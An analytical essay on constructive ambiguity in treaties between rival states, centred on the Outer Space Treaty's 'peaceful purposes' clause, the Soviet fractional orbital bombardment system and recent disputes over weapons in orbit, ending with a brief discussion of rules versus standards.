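# Constructive ambiguity and precision in agreements that restrict rival states

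## What constructive ambiguity is, and the parts of a restriction

Rival states sometimes agree to limit what each of them may do, for example by ending tests of a weapon or giving notice before moving troops near a border. The drafters can word such an agreement precisely or ambiguously. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) defines precise rules as those that state unambiguously what conduct they require, allow or forbid. Constructive ambiguity is the deliberate use of wording that each party can read its own way, so that the parties can reach an agreement that precise wording would have blocked.

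Pehar's *Diplomatic Ambiguity* describes how constructive ambiguity works. A drafter puts an ambiguous phrase at an important point in the text. One party focuses on meaning A and the other on meaning B, and each hopes, at least for the time being, that the clause contains enough to satisfy it. The two meanings must be incompatible, and the surrounding text must not show which is right. For example, "The spy put out the torch" could mean that the spy displayed the torch or extinguished it. A clause that contradicts itself would not work, because a reader would dismiss it as nonsense without trying to interpret it.

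*In Defense of Uncertainty* (Papić, 2021) describes the phrase "constructive ambiguity" as "generally attributed" to Henry Kissinger, the American Secretary of State from 1973 to 1977. Kissinger used it to describe his own method in the talks that followed the October 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli troops had encircled Egypt's Third Army. Egypt wanted them to return to their positions of 22 October, and Israel refused. The agreement they signed on 11 November committed both sides to discuss "the question of the return to the October 22 positions" within a wider deal on separating their forces. Egypt could read this as an accepted duty to return, with only the details left to discuss, while Israel could read it as a promise to talk. The talks went on, and in January 1974 the two governments agreed to separate their armies.

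Constructive ambiguity is ordinarily called fudging, and people criticized it long before Kissinger. Pehar traces the criticism to François de Callières, an eighteenth-century French writer on negotiation, who warned that obscure terms give a pretext to any sovereign who wants to restart the war. The American strategist Fred Iklé similarly thought that the loose terms of the 1945 Yalta Declaration gave Stalin cover in Poland. Pehar adds that, according to the diplomat Averell Harriman, Roosevelt knew about the ambiguities and did not mind them as long as he could give his own interpretation. Kissinger himself had once accused the Soviet Union of using Western vocabulary in a distorted sense to keep its opponents hesitant.

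Much of this criticism is about deception, where one side signs without noticing the other meaning. Constructive ambiguity in the strict sense does not require deception, since both sides can know that the text is ambiguous. Even then, one objection remains, because neither party can prove the other's reading wrong and something other than the text must decide between them. The psychologist Herbert Kelman, writing about the 1993 Oslo accord between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization, observed that purposely ambiguous terms favour the stronger party, which is better placed to settle them its own way afterwards.

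Some lawyers doubt that treaties were ever as clear as the complaint assumes. Klabbers (2025), in *Disagreement Reduced to Writing*, a title borrowed from the jurist Philip Allott, argues that much of treaty law consists of techniques for managing disagreement, except in simple bargains such as a sale from one state to another. Papić takes a middle position that seems right, arguing that lawmakers should try to state clearly what conduct they require, but that open wording is justified where states' interests or the complexity of the subject make clarity unattainable.

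### Four ways to leave a text open

Papić classifies unclear rules as vague, ambiguous, or both. A finer classification helps with restrictions on rival states, because the way to fix an unclear rule depends on what its drafters left open.

The drafters may have left two competing readings. The standard example is the UN Security Council's *Resolution 242 (1967)*, adopted on 22 November 1967, five months after Israel had captured territory from Egypt, Jordan and Syria in the Six-Day War. Its principles for peace include the "withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The dispute is over whether this means all of the territories or only some. According to Palquest, Lord Caradon, the British diplomat who sponsored the text, and others wrote that the drafters left out "the" before "territories" on purpose. On their view, Israel would withdraw from some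 of the land, but not necessarily all, once negotiations had produced the "secure and recognized boundaries" that the resolution also mentions. Their opponents point to the official French version, which has *des territoires occupés*, with the definite article.

The grammar does not settle the dispute. An English noun without an article can cover every case, as in a warning that police will tow cars parked on the pavement, which applies to all such cars. The French text supports full withdrawal more strongly, but Milestone Documents' *UN Security Council Resolution 242 on the Arab-Israeli Conflict* notes that the Council voted on the English text. Supporters of full withdrawal can also cite the preamble, which refers to the inadmissibility of acquiring territory by war. An editor's note in Fanack's *UNSC Resolution 242 November 22 1967* attributes the "all territory" reading to almost every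 UN member except Israel, without giving a count, whereas Pehar puts the United States on Israel's side at the time of adoption. The drafters also did not specify who should move first. The 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel referred to the resolution and provided for withdrawal to the old international border, which is consistent with both readings.

Vagueness is a different kind of openness, in which the wording has a clear core and unclear borderline cases. In Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), the parties undertook to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date". Talks that ended the race within two years would plainly have met that description, and talks that dragged on for half a century would not, but nobody can name the month in which early became late. The phrase has an unclear boundary rather than rival meanings,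 so a calendar date would have made it precise without requiring either side to give up its interpretation.

Drafters can also leave a term undefined. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, reserves the Moon for "peaceful purposes" without defining the phrase. A missing definition may lead to competing readings or vagueness, even if neither existed at first. The parties may not have thought the matter through, and a state can put forward a new meaning decades later, when technology gives it a reason to. The parties can fill the gap by adopting an agreed statement that defines the term.

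Finally, they can leave the meaning to a later body. This sometimes works. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, gave specific content to the "equitable solution" that is the stated goal when neighbouring states divide the continental shelf. The approach failed in the Rambouillet talks of early 1999 on the future of Kosovo. The Kosovo Albanians wanted a referendum on independence and the Serb delegation would accept no change without every party's consent, so the mediators wrote that a meeting after three years would work towards a settlement "on the basis of the will of the people", among other things. On its own, the phrase could be read two ways, but another article gave the foreign head of the civilian mission final authority to interpret the civilian parts of the agreement. Wolfgang Petritsch, the EU's mediator, advised the Serbian president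 to put his own reading of the phrase in a side letter, but the letter never came. Pehar suggests the reason was that a Serb reading was worth little if a foreign official had the last word. This is a conjecture about motive, but a sensible one, because a party will leave a meaning to a later body only if it trusts whoever will sit on it. The Serb delegation rejected the draft, and NATO's bombing began on 24 March.

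### Activity, threshold, purpose, evidence

Abbott and colleagues treat precision as a matter of degree, independent of whether a rule is legally binding and whether a third party has authority to interpret it. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security in Europe, was explicitly non-binding but moderately precise. Precision also differs from strictness. Abbott and colleagues point out that drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour may slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for an exact limit of 55.

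Precision also varies within a single rule. A restriction has an activity, a threshold (the point at which the activity becomes prohibited), a purpose that may excuse or condemn the activity, and some notion of what evidence shows a breach. In a speed limit, the activity is driving and the threshold is 50 miles per hour. An exemption for ambulances on call depends on purpose, and a reading from a calibrated radar gun is evidence. A legislature could set an exact speed and still leave courts to decide whether an off-duty paramedic was on call, or whether a police officer's guess is proof.

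Arms control agreements can also be precise about some parts of a restriction and vague about others. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which Abbott and colleagues rate as quite precise, restricts nuclear explosions whatever their purpose. But it permits underground explosions unless they cause radioactive debris "to be present" outside the state's own territory, and it doesn't specify an amount. It also has no arrangements for verifying compliance, so it leaves open what evidence would establish a violation.

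The Helsinki negotiators set an exact threshold but left open what evidence would show that a state had crossed it. States were to announce "major" military manoeuvres, defined as those involving more than 25,000 troops. The negotiators created no right of inspection, so a government that doubted its neighbour's figure had only its own intelligence to check it against.

The ambiguous part of a restriction can be the activity it bans. States without nuclear weapons agreed in Article II of the NPT not to "manufacture" them. The drafters extended the ban to all nuclear explosive devices so that a state could not excuse one as peaceful, and another article requires international safeguards on nuclear material. But the treaty does not define "manufacture", and it is unclear how much design work or component-making a state may do before it has begun to manufacture a weapon.

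The Whaling Convention of 1946, though not an arms control agreement, is a good example of a restriction that leaves the purpose open. What counts as killing a whale is clear, and the commercial catch limit has been zero since the mid-1980s. But the convention lets a government license killing "for purposes of scientific research". Japan relied on that clause for its Antarctic hunt until the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that the programme did not qualify. The dispute was about the purpose of the hunt, so counting whales more carefully would not have resolved it.

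### Who decides what an unclear term means

International law has rules for reading an unclear term, in Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which states concluded in 1969. Under Article 31 an interpreter starts in good faith from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context takes in the preamble and any agreement that all the parties made in connection with the treaty. The interpreter must also take account of later agreements between the parties about what the treaty means, and of later practice, though only practice that establishes their agreement; one state's habit of acting on its own reading is not enough. If the meaning is still ambiguous or obscure, Article 32 allows recourse to the negotiating record and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty. These rules count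 as customary law, Papić notes, which matters because the United States has never ratified the Convention. (A Security Council resolution is not a treaty, so lawyers apply the rules to Resolution 242 only by analogy.)

This procedure tends not to settle the meaning of a constructively ambiguous clause, because the negotiating record shows that the two sides knew they wanted different things. Later practice often does not help either, because each side acts on its own reading. Klabbers reports that the UN's International Law Commission, which had prepared the Convention, had to return to the subject of later agreement and practice decades afterwards, and takes this as one of several signs that the Convention left much unregulated.

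A court could choose between the readings, but the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states concerned have consented, and the United States, Russia and China do not accept its general jurisdiction. Abbott and colleagues argue that the states an imprecise international rule is meant to govern are usually the ones who interpret it, and that no legislature can overturn a self-serving interpretation. They classify the US–Soviet arms control treaties as binding and highly precise, with little authority given to third parties. That combination makes sense if each superpower expected the other to interpret the treaties in its own favor.

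Even a court with jurisdiction may not settle a dispute. Hungary and Slovakia took theirs, over a 1977 treaty on Danube dams, to the International Court of Justice, which found in 1997 that both had acted unlawfully and sent them back to negotiate. Both returned to their old positions. Papić still rejects the idea that states without a judge can do as they like, because they normally feel bound to defend their reading in legal terms, and arguing about a rule keeps them within it. Papić finds it more damaging when a government stops arguing at all, and cites the American recognition in 2019 of Israeli sovereignty over the Golan Heights, part of the land Israel captured in 1967.

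Constructive ambiguity concerns words that two or more states have accepted. When a single state leaves rivals unsure what would provoke it or how it would respond, that is usually called strategic ambiguity. The two are easy to confuse because both involve a blurred threshold. According to an abstract from YaleGlobal, ambiguity can do good when all sides in a negotiation agree to it, while a state that practises it alone adds to the risk. The abstract's examples of agreed ambiguity include the New START nuclear treaty and the Minsk agreement on eastern Ukraine, though Minsk is a weak example of the benefits since Russia's full-scale invasion of 2022. The legal difference is firmer than the claim about good and harm. When a party reads a shared clause in a way its rival thinks dishonest, the rival can point to the agreed text, invoke the Vienna rules and allege a breach. A state that makes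 a threat on its own owes nobody an interpretation and can change the threat's meaning overnight.

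## The Outer Space Treaty's "peaceful purposes"

The Outer Space Treaty contains a fairly exact ban on one class of weapons, an undefined phrase about peaceful use, and some large gaps. People often blame the phrase for problems caused by the gaps. The treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and entered into force on 10 October. In *Negotiating Issues in Forming the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space*, Dembling (1997), a member of the American delegation that negotiated the text, counts sixty signatures on the opening day.

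### What Article IV restricts

The treaty's arms control rules are in the two paragraphs of Article IV. In the first (the weapons clause), the parties undertake not to place objects carrying nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, install such weapons on celestial bodies, or station them in outer space in any other manner. The clause has no exemption for purpose, so placing a nuclear weapon in orbit breaches it even if the weapon is meant for defence. It does not affect ordinary intercontinental missiles, which cross space without going into orbit.

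The drafters did not define "weapons of mass destruction" or "place in orbit", but they did name nuclear weapons separately. According to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, when the superpowers declared the same policy in 1963, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted a loophole for nuclear-armed missile defences in orbit, and naming nuclear weapons explicitly closed it.

In the second paragraph (the Moon clause), the parties agree to use the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes". The clause forbids military bases, installations and fortifications there, as well as weapons tests of any type and military manoeuvres. It permits the use of military personnel for scientific research or any other peaceful purpose, and the use of any equipment or facility necessary for peaceful exploration.

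These lists make a garrison on the Moon illegal and allow an air force officer to collect rocks there, however "peaceful" is read. The word's meaning matters only in cases the lists leave open, such as a sensor on the lunar surface that a defence ministry uses to track a rival's satellites. Dore (1982), in *International Law and the Preservation of the Ocean Space and Outer Space*, argues that passive listening devices should be lawful even on the Moon, because no state will give up watching for threats to itself. Someone who takes "peaceful" to mean "non-military" would have to disagree.

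Many accounts also miss that the phrase covers only the Moon and other celestial bodies, not Earth orbit or the rest of the space between them. A state can therefore put spy satellites or conventional weapons into orbit without breaching Article IV. Grunert (2021), an attorney in the US Air Force, points out in *The "Peaceful Use" of Outer Space?* that international law contains no general duty to use space only for peaceful purposes. The treaty's preamble mentions the common interest in peaceful use, but a preamble helps to interpret a treaty and is not binding by itself. Article III does bind states everywhere in space, and it requires them to follow international law, including the UN Charter and its ban on the threat or use of force.

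Diplomats also seem to forget the difference between celestial bodies and the rest of outer space. Persoz (2023), in *Mitigating International Norms Through Contestation*, found that delegations to recent disarmament talks agreed that states should use all of outer space for peaceful purposes. Only one statement, from Canada, seemed to reflect the difference.

The rules on inspection have the same gap. Under Article XII, a state must open its stations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon to other parties, on a reciprocal basis and after reasonable notice. No article provides for inspection in orbit or before launch, so the treaty has no arrangements for verifying its ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

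### From the offer of 1957 to the treaty

In January 1957, before anyone had launched a satellite, the United States suggested at the UN that states put space objects under international inspection, as a first step towards using space only for peaceful and scientific purposes. On 10 October, less than a week after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the American representative Henry Cabot Lodge said that his government would join such a system without waiting for progress on other disarmament questions. In January 1958 President Eisenhower wrote to the Soviet premier that both countries were testing missiles through space and should stop now. According to Persoz, every government active in these talks, including the Soviet one, used "peaceful" to mean non-military at the time.

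The Soviet Union, which was testing its first intercontinental missile, refused. In March 1958 it offered a ban on military uses of space only if the United States gave up its bases abroad. The Western powers answered that linking the two would upset the military balance.

Meanwhile, American aims had changed. The United States needed to know how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and a satellite that photographs missile sites is hard to call non-military. In 1959 the Eisenhower administration adopted a space policy, which Grunert quotes, that ordered a study to define "peaceful uses of outer space" in the way that would best serve American interests and noted that peaceful use "does not necessarily exclude military applications". The first successful Corona spy satellite flew in 1960.

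In December 1962 Senator Albert Gore Sr. told a UN committee that peaceful meant "non-aggressive and beneficial". He said that no workable line divided military from non-military uses of space, so any activity there should be judged by whether it complied with the UN Charter. An American delegate repeated this definition in 1965. Persoz stresses that the change happened quietly, since American officials gave the new definition only in specialised committees while their government went on calling for peaceful use in public.

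Dore reports that Soviet diplomats in the UN's legal subcommittee on space pressed for an explicit ban on surveillance by "spy" satellites, and that the Americans replied that surveillance was not aggressive. The declaration of principles for space that the General Assembly adopted in December 1963 contains no such ban, and it uses the phrase "peaceful purposes" only in its preamble.

The superpowers did agree about nuclear weapons that autumn. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, the Soviet Union dropped its condition about foreign bases after the signing of the Limited Test Ban Treaty. In October 1963 the General Assembly unanimously called on states not to put weapons of mass destruction into orbit. The United States accepted this without verification provisions because it thought its tracking systems were good enough.

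The race to the Moon then made a binding treaty urgent. The Soviet probe Luna 9 made a soft landing there in February 1966, and nobody knew which country would land people first. On 16 June the United States and the Soviet Union both submitted drafts. The American draft covered only celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of outer space. The United States accepted the wider scope, but both drafts reserved only the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes. India, Japan, Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and others wanted to extend that rule to all of space, as Egypt had urged earlier on behalf of the non-aligned states. The Soviet delegation dismissed Argentina's proposal, and India's also failed. A likely reason is that the Soviet Union had photographic satellites by then.

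Much of the Moon clause comes from the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, whose principles Eisenhower proposed extending to space in 1960. Article I of the Antarctic Treaty reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and forbids "any measures of a military nature", with bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests as examples. The Moon clause forbids nearly the same activities but lacks the general ban, so readers have to infer that "peaceful" means non-military, which is clear from the Antarctic text.

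The negotiators also loosened the inspection terms. The American draft would have opened all areas and stations on the Moon to inspection "at all times", as the Antarctic Treaty does for Antarctica. The Soviet delegation objected that unannounced visits could endanger astronauts, and the final text requires notice.

Dembling describes how the two sides agreed on the lists. The Soviet delegate insisted on banning "installations" as well as bases and fortifications. In Russian, "bases" and "fortifications" suggest a military purpose, while an "installation" might be a peaceful facility that soldiers had built or lived in. The United States accepted the word, and in return the Soviet Union accepted the sentence that permits equipment for peaceful exploration. Both drafts also had articles on settling disputes, but the delegations had failed to agree on them in earlier sessions, and neither pursued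 the matter.

Hungary asked for a definition of "peaceful". Its delegate said that some authorities in the United States took the word to mean non-aggressive, a meaning the delegate called "improper". India's delegate also regretted hearing this reading. The American delegation did not repeat its definition on the record during the negotiations, and the final text does not define the word. This is constructive ambiguity in the strict sense, because the parties knew of two incompatible readings, used the phrase anyway, and gave nobody the authority to choose between them. But the superpowers protected their satellites mainly by keeping the phrase out of the rules for orbit, a method that did not depend on the ambiguity.

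### "Non-aggressive" or "non-military"

The United States has held the non-aggressive reading since 1962, and most Western governments came to share it. One argument for it starts from the UN Charter, which applies in space through Article III of the treaty and recognises a right of self-defence. Gantt (2003), in *The Concept of "Peaceful Purposes"/"Peaceful Uses"*, reasons that this right implies a right to prepare. Gore made the more practical argument that the same satellite can guide a fishing boat and a warship. The Moon clause also allows soldiers and their equipment, which would be odd if "peaceful" meant non-military.

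Practice also supports reading "peaceful" as "non-aggressive". Every American national space policy since President Carter's in 1978 has endorsed peaceful purposes and counted defence or intelligence work among them. Gantt also cites the practice of satellite organisations. The founding agreement of Inmarsat, which provides communications for ships, requires it to act "exclusively for peaceful purposes", and navies have used its satellites. More than fifty states attended talks on a new space weapons treaty in the 2000s, and the records describe "peaceful purposes" as including non-aggressive military use.

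The Soviet Union held the non-military reading when it signed. In 1966 France, Belgium and Egypt also described the Moon clause as a ban on militarising celestial bodies, and most early space lawyers agreed. Their best argument is that the other reading makes the phrase redundant, because Article III already forbids aggression everywhere in space. If "peaceful" meant only "non-aggressive", the drafters would have had no reason to reserve the Moon for peaceful purposes, and the superpowers would have had no reason to refuse to extend the rule to orbit. The treaty's permission for military personnel also supports the non-military reading, because soldiers would hardly need it if military activity were lawful in general.

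In 1980 France signed the Moon Agreement, a later treaty with few parties that repeats the phrase "peaceful purposes", and declared that the phrase merely restated the UN Charter's ban on force. Persoz infers that the non-military reading was still common, since otherwise France would not have needed the declaration.

The non-military reading of the Moon clause seems better. The American reply relies on later practice, and Grunert reports that most spacefaring states now accept the non-aggressive reading. But nearly all of that practice took place in orbit, where the clause doesn't apply. Under the Vienna rules on treaty interpretation, later practice counts only if it establishes the parties' agreement about what the treaty means. No state has run a military programme on the Moon, so the parties have had little occasion to show agreement about what the clause means there.

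Persoz reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, that interpreters should give less weight to practice that states adopt out of fear for their security. That test would be hard to apply because nearly every state acts on arms control treaties with its security in mind, and motive is not a factor in the Vienna rules. Dore argues more simply that the meaning of "peaceful" varies with context. It can mean non-military on the Moon, where the treaty bans military activity in detail, and non-aggressive in orbit, where the treaty bans only weapons of mass destruction.

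### What the open phrase achieved and cost

The treaty went from first drafts to signature in a little over seven months, and leaving "peaceful" undefined probably helped. The United States had already accepted a non-military Antarctica, so it might have accepted a definition of "peaceful" as non-military for the Moon. But governments also used "peaceful purposes" for space in general, in UN resolutions and speeches, so a binding definition for the Moon would have given the Soviet Union an argument against American satellites in orbit. Leaving the word undefined avoided that dispute. This is conjecture, since the American delegation did not explain its silence, but it fits the 1959 policy.

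The undefined phrase also did little harm to the rules for the Moon, because most of them are specific bans, such as those on bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres, that do not depend on what "peaceful" means.

Persoz sees much greater harm, arguing that the American reading gradually emptied the principle of peaceful use of its meaning. Other states, including Russia and China, then adopted similar readings to avoid having less freedom than the United States. She expects states to reinterpret the ban on the use of force next, and cites the French space defence strategy of 2019, which foresees lasers on satellites to deal with those who "come too close". She may be right about this spiral, but it is hard to blame on the Moon clause, since even a perfect definition there would not have changed the rules for orbit. The non-aligned states failed to get a rule for orbit in 1966 because the superpowers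 voted it down in substance, knowing what it would have meant.

Near the end of the 1988 negotiations over the International Space Station, Gantt writes, the partners could not agree on what "peaceful purposes" covered. They agreed to let each partner decide for the modules it supplied. This left the phrase as ambiguous as before, but it prevented a dispute because each partner knew whose interpretation governed each part of the station.

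### Bombs in partial orbit

The treaty had been in force for less than a month when the United States had to decide whether the Soviet Union was violating it. US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara announced at a news conference on 3 November 1967 that the Soviet Union was probably developing what he called a Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS).

McNamara (1967), in *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*, explained that an ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 800 miles before falling towards its target. A FOBS warhead would enter an orbit only about 100 miles up, where some early-warning radars might miss it, and a braking rocket would bring it down, generally before it had completed one orbit. Until the rocket fired, some 500 miles and three minutes from the target, nobody could tell where the warhead would land. The weapon had a smaller payload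 and poor accuracy, so McNamara thought it useful mainly for surprising American bombers on the ground. Hughes had counted eleven probable tests by August in *Tests of Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS)*, written for the State Department.

Whether this was a violation depended on what it means to "place in orbit" an object carrying nuclear weapons. The Space Review gives McNamara's reasons for saying it was not. The test vehicles carried no warhead, they came down before completing an orbit, and the treaty does not prohibit developing a weapon. When a reporter asked about a warhead that circled the Earth several times before descending, McNamara said this would break the agreement.

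State Department officials, who had no warning of the announcement, objected internally that nothing in the treaty limits it to full orbits. Their reading of the text is hard to fault. The administration overruled them, and the department later went further than McNamara had, taking the view that even a test with a nuclear weapon aboard would have been lawful because a true orbital weapon would stay up more permanently. The Space Review attributes this leniency chiefly to the need for Soviet cooperation on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet Union first deployed the missile in 1968, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War*.

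So the dispute was over the weapons clause, which looks like the precise part of Article IV, not over "peaceful purposes." The drafters had specified which weapons the clause covers but not how long an object must stay up to count as being in orbit. They could have closed the gap with an agreed statement that a warhead is in orbit once it could complete a circuit without further thrust. But the Soviet Union had been testing the system since December 1965 and might well have refused to sign.

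The lenient reading has lasted. In March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a new missile, the Sarmat, and showed a film of it taking the long way round the globe to its target. The State Department accused Russia of breaching the treaty on intermediate-range missiles but made no complaint under Article IV.

The Joint Chiefs warned in 1966 that the United States had no means of verifying whether a satellite carried a weapon of mass destruction, and the Pentagon acknowledged in a February 1967 memo that a disguised weapon might be impossible to identify. The Department of Defense suggested that the Air Force's planned crewed space station, the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, could carry out inspections, while NASA offered no system and warned of booby traps. Yet Washington did not want a right of inspection, and it instructed its negotiators to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement.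 The administration reasoned that one hidden bomb would not change the strategic balance and that nobody could hide a large number. That reasoning was sensible for bombs aimed at the ground, but it is less reassuring for a weapon meant to destroy satellites, because a single nuclear explosion in orbit can disable many of them.

### Anti-satellite weapons and the allegation of 2024

The weapons clause bans nuclear anti-satellite weapons in orbit, but the treaty has no specific rule against other anti-satellite weapons. In the 1960s the United States kept nuclear-armed missiles on the ground for use against satellites, and the clause did not cover them because they were not in orbit. China destroyed one of its own satellites with a ground-launched missile in 2007. Russia tested both ground-launched and space-based anti-satellite weapons in the year before June 2021, and Grunert notes that the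 United States called the tests "irresponsible" although existing space law did not prohibit them.

Article IX comes closest to a restriction. It requires a state to consult other states before any activity that it expects to cause "potentially harmful interference" with their peaceful use of space. This might apply to a test that scatters debris. But the duty is only to consult, and the state planning the test decides whether it has reason to expect interference.

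There is no inspection in orbit. Dore observed in 1982 that if states could lawfully orbit non-nuclear anti-satellite weapons, nobody would be able to verify that such a weapon was not nuclear.

That problem became practical in 2024, when the United States said publicly that Russia was developing a satellite carrying a nuclear device. Japan and the United States drafted a Security Council resolution that would have affirmed that parties must comply with the treaty, including its ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. The draft had 65 co-sponsors (Yamazaki, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador YAMAZAKI Kazuyuki*, 2024). On 24 April, thirteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it (Lederer, *Russia vetoes UN resolution on preventing nuclear arms race in space*).

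Russia denied having any plan to put nuclear weapons in orbit. It did not defend such weapons or offer a new reading of the clause, but objected that the draft left out other weapons. Before the veto, it had proposed an amendment, with China's support, that called on states to ban all weapons in space. The amendment failed with seven votes for, seven against and one abstention; it needed nine in favour. Russia then put the same idea forward as its own draft on 20 May, which failed by the same vote, with Switzerland abstaining (Kuramitsu, 2024, *Security Council Rejects Second Russian Space Resolution*).

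The accusation thus concerned a clause whose meaning nobody disputed and depended on facts that outsiders could not check, so a more precise text would not have helped. The counter-proposal concerned conventional weapons, which the treaty does not ban from orbit. The American and Japanese draft did go beyond the treaty in one respect. Lederer describes it as calling on states not to "develop or deploy" nuclear arms in space, as the treaty bans, but Article IV covers placing, installing and stationing them, not developing them. McNamara had relied on that difference in 1967 to excuse the Soviet tests. Even if the American allegation was correct, Russia could build the satellite without breaching Article IV, as long as it did not launch it with the device aboard.

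### Missile defence in orbit

Missile defence has twice raised the same questions. In June 1967 the *New York Times* reported that the Pentagon was planning nuclear-armed missile defences in orbit. The State Department concluded internally that these would violate the treaty, because they would station nuclear weapons in space permanently and nobody could tell a defensive nuclear weapon in orbit from an offensive one. The weapons clause was clear enough to settle the question without a public dispute.

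In January 2025 President Trump ordered the development of a missile defence, later known as Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in orbit to hit missiles shortly after launch. As of 2026, the weapons clause does not prohibit such interceptors as long as they carry no nuclear warheads. Gantt reached the same view of Article IV in 2003, writing that it does not rule out defensive lasers in Earth orbit. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 did forbid space-based defences, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

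China's foreign ministry objected in May 2025 that Golden Dome violated the treaty's principle of peaceful use. China did rely on the open phrase here, but the phrase does not bind states in orbit. Using the interceptors aggressively might still breach the Charter, but their presence in orbit would not. China's own diplomacy also counts against the objection. In 2008 China and Russia proposed a draft treaty against placing any weapons in outer space, which they updated in 2014. They would have had little need to propose this ban if the principle of peaceful use already kept conventional weapons out of orbit. The United States criticised the draft, partly because it found the term "use of force" unclear in space.

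## Why negotiators leave terms undefined

The American delegation of 1966 probably left "peaceful purposes" undefined to protect its spy satellites. Governments may also leave a term open because they disagree about it, cannot foresee the cases it will have to cover, or would rather spend the drafting time elsewhere. An exact definition can make the text harder to sell at home, reveal a secret, or show a rival what it is still allowed to do. The motive affects the chance of a later dispute. Governments that disagreed about a term already know what they will quarrel about, while those that ran out of time may turn out to agree.

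### Disagreement, foresight and the cost of drafting

Rivals who disagree do not always need constructive ambiguity. Klabbers, following the legal theorist Samantha Besson, separates disagreements over interests from disagreements over principles. When only interests are at stake, the parties can often compromise, or one can compensate the other. If one state wants a limit of 1,000 missiles and its rival wants 2,000, they can agree on 1,500, so vague wording is harder to justify in such cases. Whether Kosovo should be independent had no such midpoint, which helps to explain why the mediators at Rambouillet fell back on the phrase "the will of the people".

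Even governments that agree may leave terms undefined because they cannot foresee every case. The Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community in 1957, banned price-fixing by name, but its drafters could not list every other anticompetitive practice that firms might invent. Abbott and colleagues describe how the drafters therefore added a general ban on agreements whose "object or effect" was to distort competition, and left the European Court to apply it.

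An exact term can also go out of date. Many tax treaties let a country tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there, such as an office. Waibel, in *A Theory of Boilerplate in International Agreements*, traces these treaties to a League of Nations blueprint of the 1920s. Digital companies now earn money in countries where they have no such presence, and governments have found the treaties difficult and contentious to update. Chayes and Chayes (1993) explain in *On Compliance* that an amendment needs the same ratification as the original treaty, so a dissatisfied party can block it. Treaty lawyers avoid the need for amendments by giving some body the power to interpret the text, or by putting technical matters in an annex that the parties can change by vote. Rival states seldom accept such a body, so an open term helps them adapt only if they can agree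 on how it applies when a new case arises.

Negotiators may also leave terms undefined because drafting takes time and effort. The UN Conference on the Law of the Sea needed more than ten years and many committees to produce its convention, which a new American administration then found unacceptable. States can save effort by copying wording from earlier agreements, as the drafters of the Moon clause did with the Antarctic Treaty. Waibel points out that copying can be risky, because negotiators may not think through the effects of the borrowed words. Specialist finance lawyers made this mistake with the *pari passu* clause, a standard clause in government bonds. They gave it little thought until a New York judge read it as requiring a government to pay its bondholders in proportion. Waibel offers hypotheses for later testing, so it is unknown how often states copy without thinking.

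### Approval at home, secrets and permissions

A delegation negotiates with its own government before it meets the other side. Chayes and Chayes report that before the talks that led to the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, the State Department drafted the American position and nine other bodies cleared it, including the Department of Commerce, NASA and the budget office. American positions on arms control went through the Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA, among others. An exact term gives each of these bodies something definite to object to. Some delegations have no settled position before talks begin, and Klabbers remarks that negotiators often arrive with unclear or contradictory instructions, or with none.

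An undefined term also helps leaders defend an agreement in public, as Kissinger's clause on the October 22 positions could for both Egypt and Israel. But each government then commits itself to its own reading in front of its own people, which makes a later compromise more embarrassing.

Proposing a definition can also reveal information. If a state asks for a ban on radars above a certain power, its rival may infer that weaker radars cannot track the state's newest missile, or that the state already has a weaker radar that works well. Parties to commercial contracts hold back proposals for the same reason. The risk is greatest for a government that wants an exemption for one particular device, because the request nearly discloses that the device exists.

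An exact limit also shows a rival how far it can go. Abbott and colleagues note that drafters can use precision to create exceptions and loopholes that weaken a rule. If the Outer Space Treaty had defined an object in orbit as one that has completed a full circuit of the Earth, Soviet engineers could have designed their bombardment system to come down just short of one. (The undefined phrase left them the same opening, because the United States chose to read it that way.)

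Some drafters go further and hope that a vague limit will make the other side keep well clear of it. In *Ambiguous Contracts*, Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2024) prove that this can work in a model where a principal pays an agent to do a job. The principal chooses to leave the agent unsure which of several payment schemes will apply. If the agent is cautious and picks the action with the best worst case, the principal can gain from the ambiguity, and there is no ceiling on the gain. The result depends on that caution, and a state that expects to win arguments about the text, or doubts that anyone will punish it, has no reason to plan for the strictest reading. The model therefore leaves open the empirical question of how states behave under vague limits.

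### Rules and standards

Domestic lawmakers have long faced the choice of whether to define a term now or later. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is set. A lawmaker fixes the content of a rule before people act, as with a speed limit of 50 miles per hour. A standard, such as a ban on reckless driving, gets its content afterwards, when a court applies it to what a driver did. Kaplow treats the law's level of detail as a separate matter, since a lawmaker can write a crude rule and a court can apply a standard with great subtlety.

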